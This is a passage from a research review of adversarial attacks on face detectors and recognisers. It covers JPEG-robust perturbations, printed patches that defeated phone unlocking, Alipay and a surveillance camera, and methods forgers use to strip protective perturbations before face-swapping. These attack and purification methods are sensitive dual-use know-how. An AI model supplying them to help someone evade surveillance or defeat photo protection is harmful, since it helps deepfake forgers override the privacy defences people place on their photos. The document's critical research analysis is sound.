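An attacker can prepare for JPEG compression by including it in the optimisation. But compression involves rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the optimiser can't use it directly. Fardin and colleagues round normally when compressing the image, but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. The optimisation can then favour coarser patterns that survive compression. Their perturbations, which target image generators, beat an earlier method at all nine JPEG settings they tried, but they tested only four photos and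 measured success indirectly. They describe their work as the first of its kind, although *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) credits Shin and Song with an earlier attack that also computed gradients through an approximation of JPEG.

### Processing after transfer

All the compression tests on face detectors used white-box perturbations. Zhu and colleagues tested transfer and compression separately, so their results don't show how well a transferred perturbation survives compression during an upload. Perturbations generated on S³FD lowered RetinaFace's F1-score only to 66.9% before any processing. Weakening them even modestly could matter, because many of the faces they hide may be only just below the detection threshold.

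Some evidence on the combination comes from face recognition. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, computed perturbations on three recognisers and tested them on a fourth. Most researchers in this field shrink the whole photo to the recogniser's input size. A deployed system instead finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and crops it. Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same altered photos through both procedures.

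A standard momentum attack prevented recognition in 54.8% of cases with the whole photo, but the realistic crop cut that rate by 30.5 points, or 56%. The researchers' own earlier attack, which relies on coarser patterns, fell 6.9 points from 92.9%. That attack could change some colour values by up to 26 out of 255, compared with 16 for the standard one, and success rates near 100% can hide a loss. But the difference also appears in the similarity scores, where the crop raised the similarity between altered and original photos by 0.109 for the standard attack and 0.013 for the earlier one.

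The main cause of this loss was resampling, the calculation of new pixels from old ones. Cutting away part of the perturbation contributed little. When Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the sampling grid by half an output pixel, without changing the scale or the crop, the standard attack lost up to 55.5 points and the coarser one lost at most 3.5.

A half-pixel shift can erase a pattern of alternating brighter and darker pixels, because each new pixel is the average of a brighter one and a darker one. A wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps over 99% of its contrast after the same shift.

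On three newer recognisers that weren't used to compute either attack, the standard attack lost 90% to 98% of its effect and the coarser one lost 20% to 69%. Including the cropping and scaling in the calculation recovered much of the loss. Face detectors often resize photos too, so fine transferred perturbations probably also lose some of their effect there, but the size of the loss could be quite different.

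Extreme compression has also weakened transferred attacks on recognisers. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed cropped faces to 512 or 1,024 bytes, far smaller than a photo on a social network. Conventional formats removed much more of the perturbation's effect at 512 bytes than at 1,024, and JPEG 2000 usually removed the most. Compression by neural networks removed about the same amount at both sizes.

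### Patterns that work from many viewpoints

An attacker standing in front of a camera can't change every pixel, so physical attacks use printed patches, whose colours the attacker can choose freely. How a patch looks in the image depends on the printer, the light, the distance, the angle and the camera.

The usual solution is to optimise the pattern for many viewing conditions together, a technique called expectation over transformation. If p is the pattern, t a randomly chosen viewing condition and s the detector's score for the face, the attacker minimises

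L(p) = E_t[s(t(p))],

where E_t is the average over viewing conditions. The following scores are invented.

| Pattern | Facing the camera | Head turned | Dim light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An attacker who used only the first condition would choose A, which fails in the other two. Averaging the scores across all three conditions favors B, which stays below a threshold of 0.5 in each. But a low average doesn't guarantee that a pattern works in every condition. If a pattern scored 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80, its average would be 0.30, but the detector would still find the face in dim light.

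Kaziakhmedov and colleagues used this technique in their 2019 attack on MTCNN. They took photos of a person with different head positions and brightness levels, digitally fitted the pattern to the surface in each photo, and adjusted it to minimise the face probability from P-Net, MTCNN's first network. They also penalised sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. They added this penalty for appearance, but it should also help the pattern survive a camera, which tends to lose fine detail.

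The researchers filmed the printed patterns close up, at medium range and from farther away. MTCNN missed the face far more often with the patterns than without them, whether the patterns were on the skin or on a medical mask. The attack required MTCNN's weights, and according to the paper, it doesn't transfer well to people who were not in the photos used to compute the patterns.

Later attacks on face recognition simulate more of the physical scene. *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes one that models how a sticker bends and its colours shift, and another that reconstructs the face in 3D to vary the viewpoint and lighting.

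### Drawing attention away from the face

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, tried to fool detectors whose weights and architecture they did not use. Their method begins with a heat map of the parts of an image that contribute most to a detector's face score. If A_r is the r-th channel of features in the network and α_r is the average gradient of the face score with respect to that channel, the map is

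H = max(0, Σ_r α_r · A_r),

computed separately at each position. On an ordinary photo, the map is brightest over the face. Ma and colleagues averaged the maps of three public detectors, MTCNN, PyramidBox and FaceBoxes, and looked for a pattern that minimised the variance of the result. A map with the values 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 in four regions has a variance of 0.14, while one with 0.25 everywhere has a variance of zero. The attack thus spreads the detectors' attention evenly over the image. As in the MTCNN attack, the calculation covered photos taken at several distances and angles and in different light.

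The attack uses gradients both in its heat map and to update the patch, although the paper presents attention as an alternative to gradients, which it describes as too dependent on a single model. The attack differs in its objective, which concerns features inside the detectors instead of their final scores. Attacks on features also transferred better than attacks on scores in the earlier tests on general object detectors.

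The main test used two research detectors, Light-DSFD and Yoloface, with 200 photos of people wearing patches at each of three distances. At 60 cm, the attack hid the face in 97.5% of the photos. It did better than the MTCNN patch and an earlier black-box attack at every distance.

At the same distance, adding PyramidBox to MTCNN as a source raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, and adding FaceBoxes raised it by another 12. If the 97.5% includes both gains, MTCNN alone would have reached about 45%. Part of the first gain may come from choosing PyramidBox, since its perturbations transferred almost perfectly to DSFD in the FacePoison tests. But Ma and colleagues report that other combinations with the same number of sources worked about as well, which suggests the particular choice mattered less.

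### Phones, apps and newer detectors

Ma and colleagues also tried their patches on four smartphones, a Windows laptop, the photo app B612, the payment app Alipay and a surveillance camera that measured body temperature. The seventeen participants also wore random-texture patches that covered just as much of the face, as a control, because covering part of a face can hide it from a detector even without an adversarial pattern.

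The devices still detected faces with the random patches. Alipay, for example, prompted the wearer to adjust the angle of their face, but with the adversarial patch it reported finding no face. The adversarial patch also stopped the surveillance camera's temperature sensor from working, because the sensor depended on face detection.

These results show that a patch computed without access to a commercial product can fool it. The paper says the results were consistent across people and conditions, but it presents them mainly as example pictures and gives no success rate for each device, so readers can't check how often the patch failed. The phones date from 2018 and 2019, so the results may not apply to current ones.

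The patches disrupted face unlocking on the three phones that relied on an ordinary camera. They did not interfere with Face ID on the iPhone, because it projects infrared dots to measure the shape of the face.

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues measured how far the patch lowered the confidence of six newer detectors: RetinaFace, CenterFace, YOLO8Face, SCRFD, DBFace and UltraFace. They took 50 photos for each combination of three distances and two light levels. The patch worked against most of the detectors in most conditions, but YOLO8Face and DBFace partly resisted it in good light. UltraFace could not find faces in the dark even without a patch, so the test could not measure the patch's effect on it there.

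Detectors were generally more confident in good light, with or without a patch. Distance had a less consistent effect. In good light, confidence rose steadily for three detectors as the wearer moved away, but for the other three it fell between 30 and 60 cm and rose again at 90 cm. Ma and colleagues suggest that a distant patch appears less clearly in the image, and that some detectors blur it further by shrinking the photo.

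Results were similar for videos of a person moving their head and changing expression. The measure was the number of frames in which one detector found the face.

| Video | Frames | Frames with a detected face |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 30 cm | 575 | 3 (0.5%) |
| Patch, 60 cm | 645 | 11 (1.7%) |
| Patch, 90 cm | 352 | 19 (5.4%) |
| No patch, all three distances | 647 | 647 (100%) |

A success rate per frame can overstate how well the patch protects someone from a surveillance system. At 30 frames a second, the video at 90 cm lasts about 12 seconds, and the detector found the face 19 times. A system that saves every detected face would have saved 19 pictures, while one that requires several detections in a row might have saved none.

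All the measured distances were under a metre, so the results are more relevant to phones and payment terminals than to ceiling cameras. The patches are also conspicuous, and they quickly lost their effect when made smaller. A version designed to look like decoration on a medical mask was only slightly less successful against Yoloface, but Ma and colleagues say people may still notice their patches. They also expect that long distances, blur or very poor light could make the attack fail.

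### Patches behind the person

A patch that doesn't cover the face would be less intrusive, but it has to influence the detector from outside the face. In *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) filled the background of digital images with a repeated pattern and left the person unchanged. They computed and tested the pattern on the same detector, S³FD. The two rival methods in the table each place a single patch in the image.

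| Images | Method | Real faces | Faces found | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small faces | DPatch | 3,000 | 2,977 | 0 |
| Small faces | Lee and Kolter | 3,000 | 2,967 | 38,235 |
| Small faces | Okano and colleagues | 3,000 | 1,967 | 7 |
| Large faces | DPatch | 3,315 | 3,305 | 617 |
| Large faces | Lee and Kolter | 3,315 | 3,287 | 26,866 |
| Large faces | Okano and colleagues | 3,315 | 3,227 | 56 |

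The background pattern hid about a third of the small faces but less than 3% of the large ones. Lee and Kolter's patch hid almost no faces but produced so many false boxes that the data utility quality on small faces would be −11.8.

Okano and colleagues did not print their pattern, so its effect in front of a camera is unknown. They wanted it to push boxes off the faces, but it seems to have suppressed most of the missing boxes instead. The detector missed 1,033 small faces and produced only 7 false boxes, whereas a box moved too far off a face would have counted as a false detection. These counts don't fit well with their suggestion that small faces are easier to hide because a slight shift greatly reduces the overlap.

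### Distance and light in other tests

Physical tests by other groups have mostly used general object or person detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of patches with a phone camera, at five light levels and from different angles. The detector's average precision rose from 60% at the nearest position to 85% at 9 metres, so the patches lost much of their effect with distance. They also worked less well in brighter light, which is consistent with the partial resistance of YOLO8Face and DBFace.

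*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) tested patches designed to keep working when their apparent size changes. In trials with real people, the patches were more reliable than an older patch in most scenes, but they remained sensitive to light, pose and position. In a set of especially difficult cases, they failed under most shifts and rotations.

No independent group appears to have repeated Ma and colleagues' tests on face detectors. *AdvScene* (2026) describes evaluation of physical attacks as still limited, despite progress in designing them.

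## Can perturbed photos protect people from face-swapping?

Li and colleagues in 2019 and Zhu and colleagues in 2024 proposed that people perturb their photos before posting them, so that forgers can't swap their faces into videos. The argument runs as follows:

1. A forger needs many cropped pictures of the victim's face.
2. The forger uses a face detector to crop them.
3. The perturbation makes the detector miss the face or crop something else.
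4. The bad crops ruin the forgery, either while the forger trains the face-swapping model or when they feed a photo into it.

A perturbation can make a known detector fail. Whether that stops a forger depends on the other assumptions behind this defense and on what the forger does next.

### How many photos does a forger need?

The original face-swapping programs need many photos of the victim. A typical model has one encoder, which compresses any face into a list of numbers, and two decoders, one for each person, which turn those numbers back into a face. The victim's decoder must learn from a large set of the victim's cropped faces, which are used only during training. To make the forgery, the forger encodes another person's face from a video and decodes it with the victim's decoder, which produces the victim's face with the other person's expression.

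Newer face-swapping models need no training on the victim. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call these models subject-agnostic in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*. The models extract an identity from a single source photo and transfer it to a target image. A forger using one needs only one good crop and can draw the box around the face by hand. Even drawing boxes on 1,000 photos would take less than an hour and a half at five seconds each. This manual work would deter someone who wants to process thousands of strangers, but probably not someone with a particular victim in mind.

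Lyu and colleagues therefore attacked the features that represent identity instead of the detector, which hand-cropping would not undo. They changed the lighting of each photo and added a perturbation of at most 2% of the colour range, computed using eight face recognisers. They then tested three face-swapping models built on GANs, an older type of image generator. A recogniser failed to rank the right person first for 70% to 81% of the faces swapped from protected source photos, compared with less than 2% for unprotected ones. The best of eight earlier protections reached 37.5% on one of these models and less than 16% on the other two. But viewers gave 34.5% of the protected photos one of the two worst ratings for visible artefacts, compared with 7.4% of the originals.

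For a model that does need many crops, videos are a convenient source. FacePoison, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, took an average of 7.5 seconds to perturb one frame, so a one-minute video with 1,800 frames would take almost four hours. Their faster version computes the perturbation for one frame, then moves it along with the face using optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture shifts between frames. After a certain number of frames, it computes a new perturbation. This takes 0.27 seconds per frame, or about eight minutes for the same video.

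The faster version is also weaker. Five detectors averaged an F1-score of 34.5% against it, compared with 5.5% when every frame had its own perturbation. A detector with an F1-score of 34.5% finds at least 21% of the faces, which would give the forger more than 370 usable crops from that one-minute video.

### Tests on eleven face-swapping models

Seven of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested need training on the victim. For each of five detectors, they trained all seven on three pairs of people, once with clean photos, once with photos containing random noise, and once with photos in which FacePoison had perturbed one of the two people, giving 315 trained models. They then fed correctly cropped faces into each model and measured the structural similarity (SSIM) of its output, presumably to the output after clean training. The table gives the results for Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity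 videos, as percentages.

| Face-swapping model | Random noise | RetinaFace | YOLO5Face | PyramidBox | S³FD | DSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 90.5–90.8 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 83.9 |
| LightWeight | 92.2–92.4 | 71.4 | 77.0 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 86.9 |
| IAE | 92.1–92.3 | 48.5 | 1.7 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| DFaker | 89.3–89.9 | 41.9 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 56.7 |
| DFLH | 92.8–93.2 | 49.4 | 2.4 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
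| CDFv1 | 88.7–88.9 | 42.9 | 25.1 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 81.5 |
| CDFv2 | 90.6–91.2 | 48.9 | 3.2 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 85.0 |

Random noise barely affects the detectors, so the scores of about 90% probably reflect ordinary differences between training runs. With S³FD and DSFD, most scores were only 4 to 17 points lower, although the attack had almost completely disabled both detectors. The effect was much larger on another collection of videos, FaceForensics++, where SSIM fell from 79–85% to 33–59% with PyramidBox as the detector.

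The lowest scores come from the way the experiment handled missing faces. YOLO5Face found no faces at all in the perturbed photos, so Zhu and colleagues trained the models on black images, and the models learned to produce them. A real forger would discard the black images, or notice that the software had found nothing. If the detector failed on only some of the photos, discarding the black images would leave a smaller but clean training set. The SSIM scores therefore overstate the protection wherever black images contributed to them. Black images also don't explain why Origin and LightWeight still scored 70.4% and 77.0% with the same detector.

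FacePoison also has to cover most of the photos the forger collects. When it spoiled only a fifth of the training faces, SSIM stayed around 90%, about the same as with random noise. Many people already have unprotected photos online, and friends and employers post more.

The other four models are subject-agnostic, so Zhu and colleagues used the models' published weights and perturbed one of the two input pictures. They fed each model a randomly chosen box from the detector's output, or a blank image if the detector returned no boxes. The SSIM scores are averaged over four video collections, and the table gives their range across the four models and five detectors.

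| Perturbed picture | Random noise | FacePoison |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 97.0–99.8% | 39.8–94.3% |
| Target | 87.3–91.0% | 13.8–45.8% |

If the terms have their usual meaning, the source supplies the identity and the target is the picture that receives it. FacePoison would then disrupt the output more when it protects the person whose footage the forger alters than when it protects the person whose face the forger steals. But a forgery can have a high SSIM score and still not look like the source, because most of the picture comes from the target. A face recogniser, like the one Lyu and colleagues used, would have been a better test of whether the stolen identity survived.

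In every face-swapping test, Zhu and colleagues cropped the faces with the same detector they had attacked, so the experiments don't show whether the protection works against a forger who uses a different one. Judging by their detection results, it often wouldn't, since RetinaFace still found at least half of the faces in photos perturbed to fool S³FD.

The same problem affects Zhu and colleagues' comparison of FacePoison with CMUA and DF-RAP, two protections that target image generators directly. On Celeb-DF, both left SSIM at about 76% or higher for every subject-agnostic model, and FacePoison did much better in most cases. However, CMUA and DF-RAP had to transfer to models they were not designed for, while FacePoison was designed with access to the detector it attacked. The results therefore support a narrower advantage than the broader applicability Zhu and colleagues claim. A perturbation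 that defeats the forger's detector works whichever face-swapping model the forger uses next.

### The forger moves second

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) examined a similar defence against face recognition in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. The tools Fawkes and LowKey perturb people's photos so that a recogniser trained on the perturbed photos will fail to identify those people in later, unaltered ones. *Fawkes* (2020) claimed at least 95% protection, no matter how the other side trained its recogniser.

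Radiya-Dixit and colleagues objected that this ignores the order of moves. In each round of the game they describe, the user posts new photos and the company that trains the recogniser adds them to its collection. The user has to choose a perturbation before posting and can't change it once the company has a copy, but the company can wait for a training method that resists the perturbations used up to some round. It can then train on the photos from those rounds and ignore everything posted later. A better perturbation next year won't help, because the company already has enough photos and faces change slowly. The user therefore can't keep responding to the company's improvements, as they could in an arms race.

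Their experiments with 530 celebrities support this argument. An updated version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate on the recogniser it targeted but failed against MagFace, a newer recogniser. LowKey still worked on MagFace but failed against a recogniser built on CLIP, a general image model. When a user perturbed half their photos with the first version of Fawkes and half with the updated one, the targeted recogniser made errors only 6% of the time.

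A company that doesn't want to wait can use the protection tool itself to perturb other people's photos and train its model on them. Before this training, the tools raised the error rate for protected users to between 55% and 77%. Afterwards, their error rate was no higher than anyone else's. A single unprotected photo was also enough to undermine the protection.

These results concern recognisers, so applying them to face detectors is an inference, but in both cases people must perturb their photos before the adversary chooses a model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that people who alter their appearance in front of a recogniser already in use have an advantage, because they can adapt to it. Someone who fools a detector by wearing an adversarial patch in front of a camera has the same advantage, but someone who posts a perturbed photo cannot adapt it to a detector the forger chooses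 later.

A forger may even have an easier task than the recognition company, which can't check millions of photos by eye. The forger can look at each crop to see whether it contains a face. They can also run several detectors and keep every box that contains a face, so the perturbation has to defeat every detector.

One of those detectors could be non-neural, such as Dlib's. Zhu and colleagues expect FacePoison to have trouble affecting it, but they report no test. Older detectors handle unusual poses and partly covered faces less well, but this matters little to a forger who can choose front-facing photos.

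*DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes another way an attacker can exploit moving second. Its tracker starts with one photo of a person and adds every newly recognised photo to its reference collection. Perturbations made by the same tool tend to resemble one another, so each protected photo the tracker recognises makes the next one easier to recognise. Clip2Protect, which hides identity behind generated make-up, protected fewer than 20% of photos against this tracker. Varying the changes from photo to photo raised the protection rate by more than 40%. This variation may not help against a forger who switches detectors, because that method doesn't rely on the perturbations being alike.

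*SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), a survey that also covers tools for blocking face detection, notes that these tools are designed to work against large systems that don't target anyone in particular. It predicts that most would fail against a more targeted effort. A forger who wants to put a specific person's face into a video is making such a targeted effort.

Zhu and colleagues argue that perturbing photos is still useful because even a protection that forgers can break slows them down. They aim to deter the bulk reuse of automatically detected faces. Ben Zhao, who helped develop Fawkes, told UChicago CS that he expected short-term countermeasures but a lasting role for such tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues instead called for legislation, and warned that people who trusted the protection might post photos they would otherwise have kept private. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning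 is Hitting a Wall* agrees with their analysis but still favours technical stopgaps, because laws change slowly and differ between countries.

The argument that perturbing photos makes more work for forgers is strongest when they process large numbers of photos automatically with a detector that the perturbation defeats. It is weak when a forger targets one person, because checking a few photos and cropping them by hand takes very little effort.

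### Removing the perturbation

A forger can also keep the same detector and clean the photo. Zhu and colleagues tested this with NRP, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. The table gives the detectors' F1-scores and the smallest share of faces they could have found after cleaning, calculated from the F1-score by assuming no false boxes.

| Detector | Clean | FacePoison | FacePoison, then NRP | Faces found after NRP |
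|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 94.0% | 0.6% | 54.5% | at least 37% |
| YOLO5Face | 98.4% | 0.3% | 72.5% | at least 57% |
| PyramidBox | 98.7% | 0.4% | 86.2% | at least 76% |
| S³FD | 98.0% | 3.9% | 78.5% | at least 65% |
| DSFD | 98.6% | 5.0% | 81.7% | at least 69% |

Zhu and colleagues call this a partial recovery, but it would be enough for many forgers. With PyramidBox, a forger with 200 single-face photos would recover about 150 faces or more. FacePoison's code is also public, so a forger could use it to perturb other photos and train a purifier on the original and perturbed versions, much as a recognition company could with Fawkes.

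More recent work removes perturbations meant to protect photos from image generators. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the purifier is itself a generator, which rebuilds the photo before the forger edits it. The protector computes the perturbation on one model, and the forger rebuilds the photo with a model of a different design. If the perturbation doesn't transfer to that model, the rebuilt photo largely lacks it. Across 2,100 editing tasks and six protections, purification made edits of the protected photos 3 to 6 decibels closer to edits of the clean ones, which cuts the squared error by half to three quarters.

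A perturbation that fails to fool a second detector leaves the person in the photo unprotected against software that uses it, but the perturbation remains in the photo and can still fool the first detector. Once a generator has rebuilt the photo without the perturbation, the forger has a clean copy to use with any software. That copy should also work with any face detector, although Zhao and colleagues tested only image editing.

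Compression and resizing can remove much of a photo's protection even without a purifier. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) compressed protected portraits as JPEGs at quality 75 and then halved their width and height. They compared face edits made from these portraits with edits made from clean ones. For DF-RAP, which was designed to survive compression on social networks, the SSIM between the two sets of edits rose from 0.51 to 0.88, so most of the protection was lost. FacePoison withstood compression and resizing in separate tests, but Zhu and colleagues did not report a test of one followed by the other.

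Attempts to make perturbations harder to remove have had mixed results. *Fragile by Design* (2025) reports that two defences against personalised image generation worked well on unpurified photos but failed completely after purification with a diffusion model. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a perturbation that survived such purification, but the method assumes white-box access, and a person posting a photo can't know which purifier a forger will use.

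### Training a detector to resist

Developers can also make the detector itself harder to fool. The standard method is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. In its usual form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

E[max_{‖z‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(x + z, y; θ)],

where x is a training image, y the correct answer, ℓ the loss and E the average over all images. At each step, the developer computes the perturbation z that does the most damage to the current network, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The perturbations change as the network changes, so training takes much longer than usual.

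Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested a simpler version of adversarial training on five deepfake detectors. They computed the perturbations once, on ordinary detectors, then trained new detectors from scratch on 80% clean and 20% perturbed images. They used three attacks: FGSM, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient; PGD, which takes several; and FPBA, which also exploits patterns in an image's frequencies. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 9 out of 255.

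All the detectors were trained on FaceForensics++. The table shows how often they misclassified attacked images from that dataset and from Celeb-DF, averaged over the three attacks. "Same" and "other" indicate whether the source detector had the same architecture as the target.

| Perturbed images used in training | FaceForensics++, same | FaceForensics++, other | Celeb-DF, same | Celeb-DF, other |
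|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| FGSM, own architecture | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA, several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three attacks, own architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

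Adversarial training worked very well on images from the training collection, especially when it included several attacks and architectures. On Celeb-DF, it usually made the detectors slightly easier to fool. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned to recognise the perturbations in their training data instead of becoming robust in general. In a separate test, an attack left out of training succeeded 30% to 36% of the time, even on FaceForensics++ images perturbed using a model with the same architecture as the target.

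The Celeb-DF figures also include mistakes the detectors would have made without an attack, because Serrano and colleagues counted every misclassified image as a success for the attack. Before adversarial training, the detectors ranked a random fake above a random genuine image 95.4% of the time on FaceForensics++ and only 79.8% on Celeb-DF. Adversarial training hardly changed the first figure and raised the second by two or three points, so it did not make the detectors less accurate on clean images.

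Serrano and colleagues computed all the test perturbations on the original detectors, so even the 1.1% in the table does not come from a white-box attack on the retrained ones. An attacker with access to the new weights could probably do much better. The test is closer to the situation of people trying to protect their photos, who cannot adapt the perturbation in a photo that is already online.

A forger also has an easier task than a developer who wants a generally robust detector, because the forger's detector only has to resist perturbations that are already in the photos. If a public tool made them, the forger can use it to produce training examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used this approach successfully against Fawkes and LowKey, and their recogniser remained robust on a second collection of faces. A face detector would have to learn to place boxes correctly as well as to resist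 the perturbation, so neither their results nor those for deepfake detectors show how well the approach would work against FacePoison.
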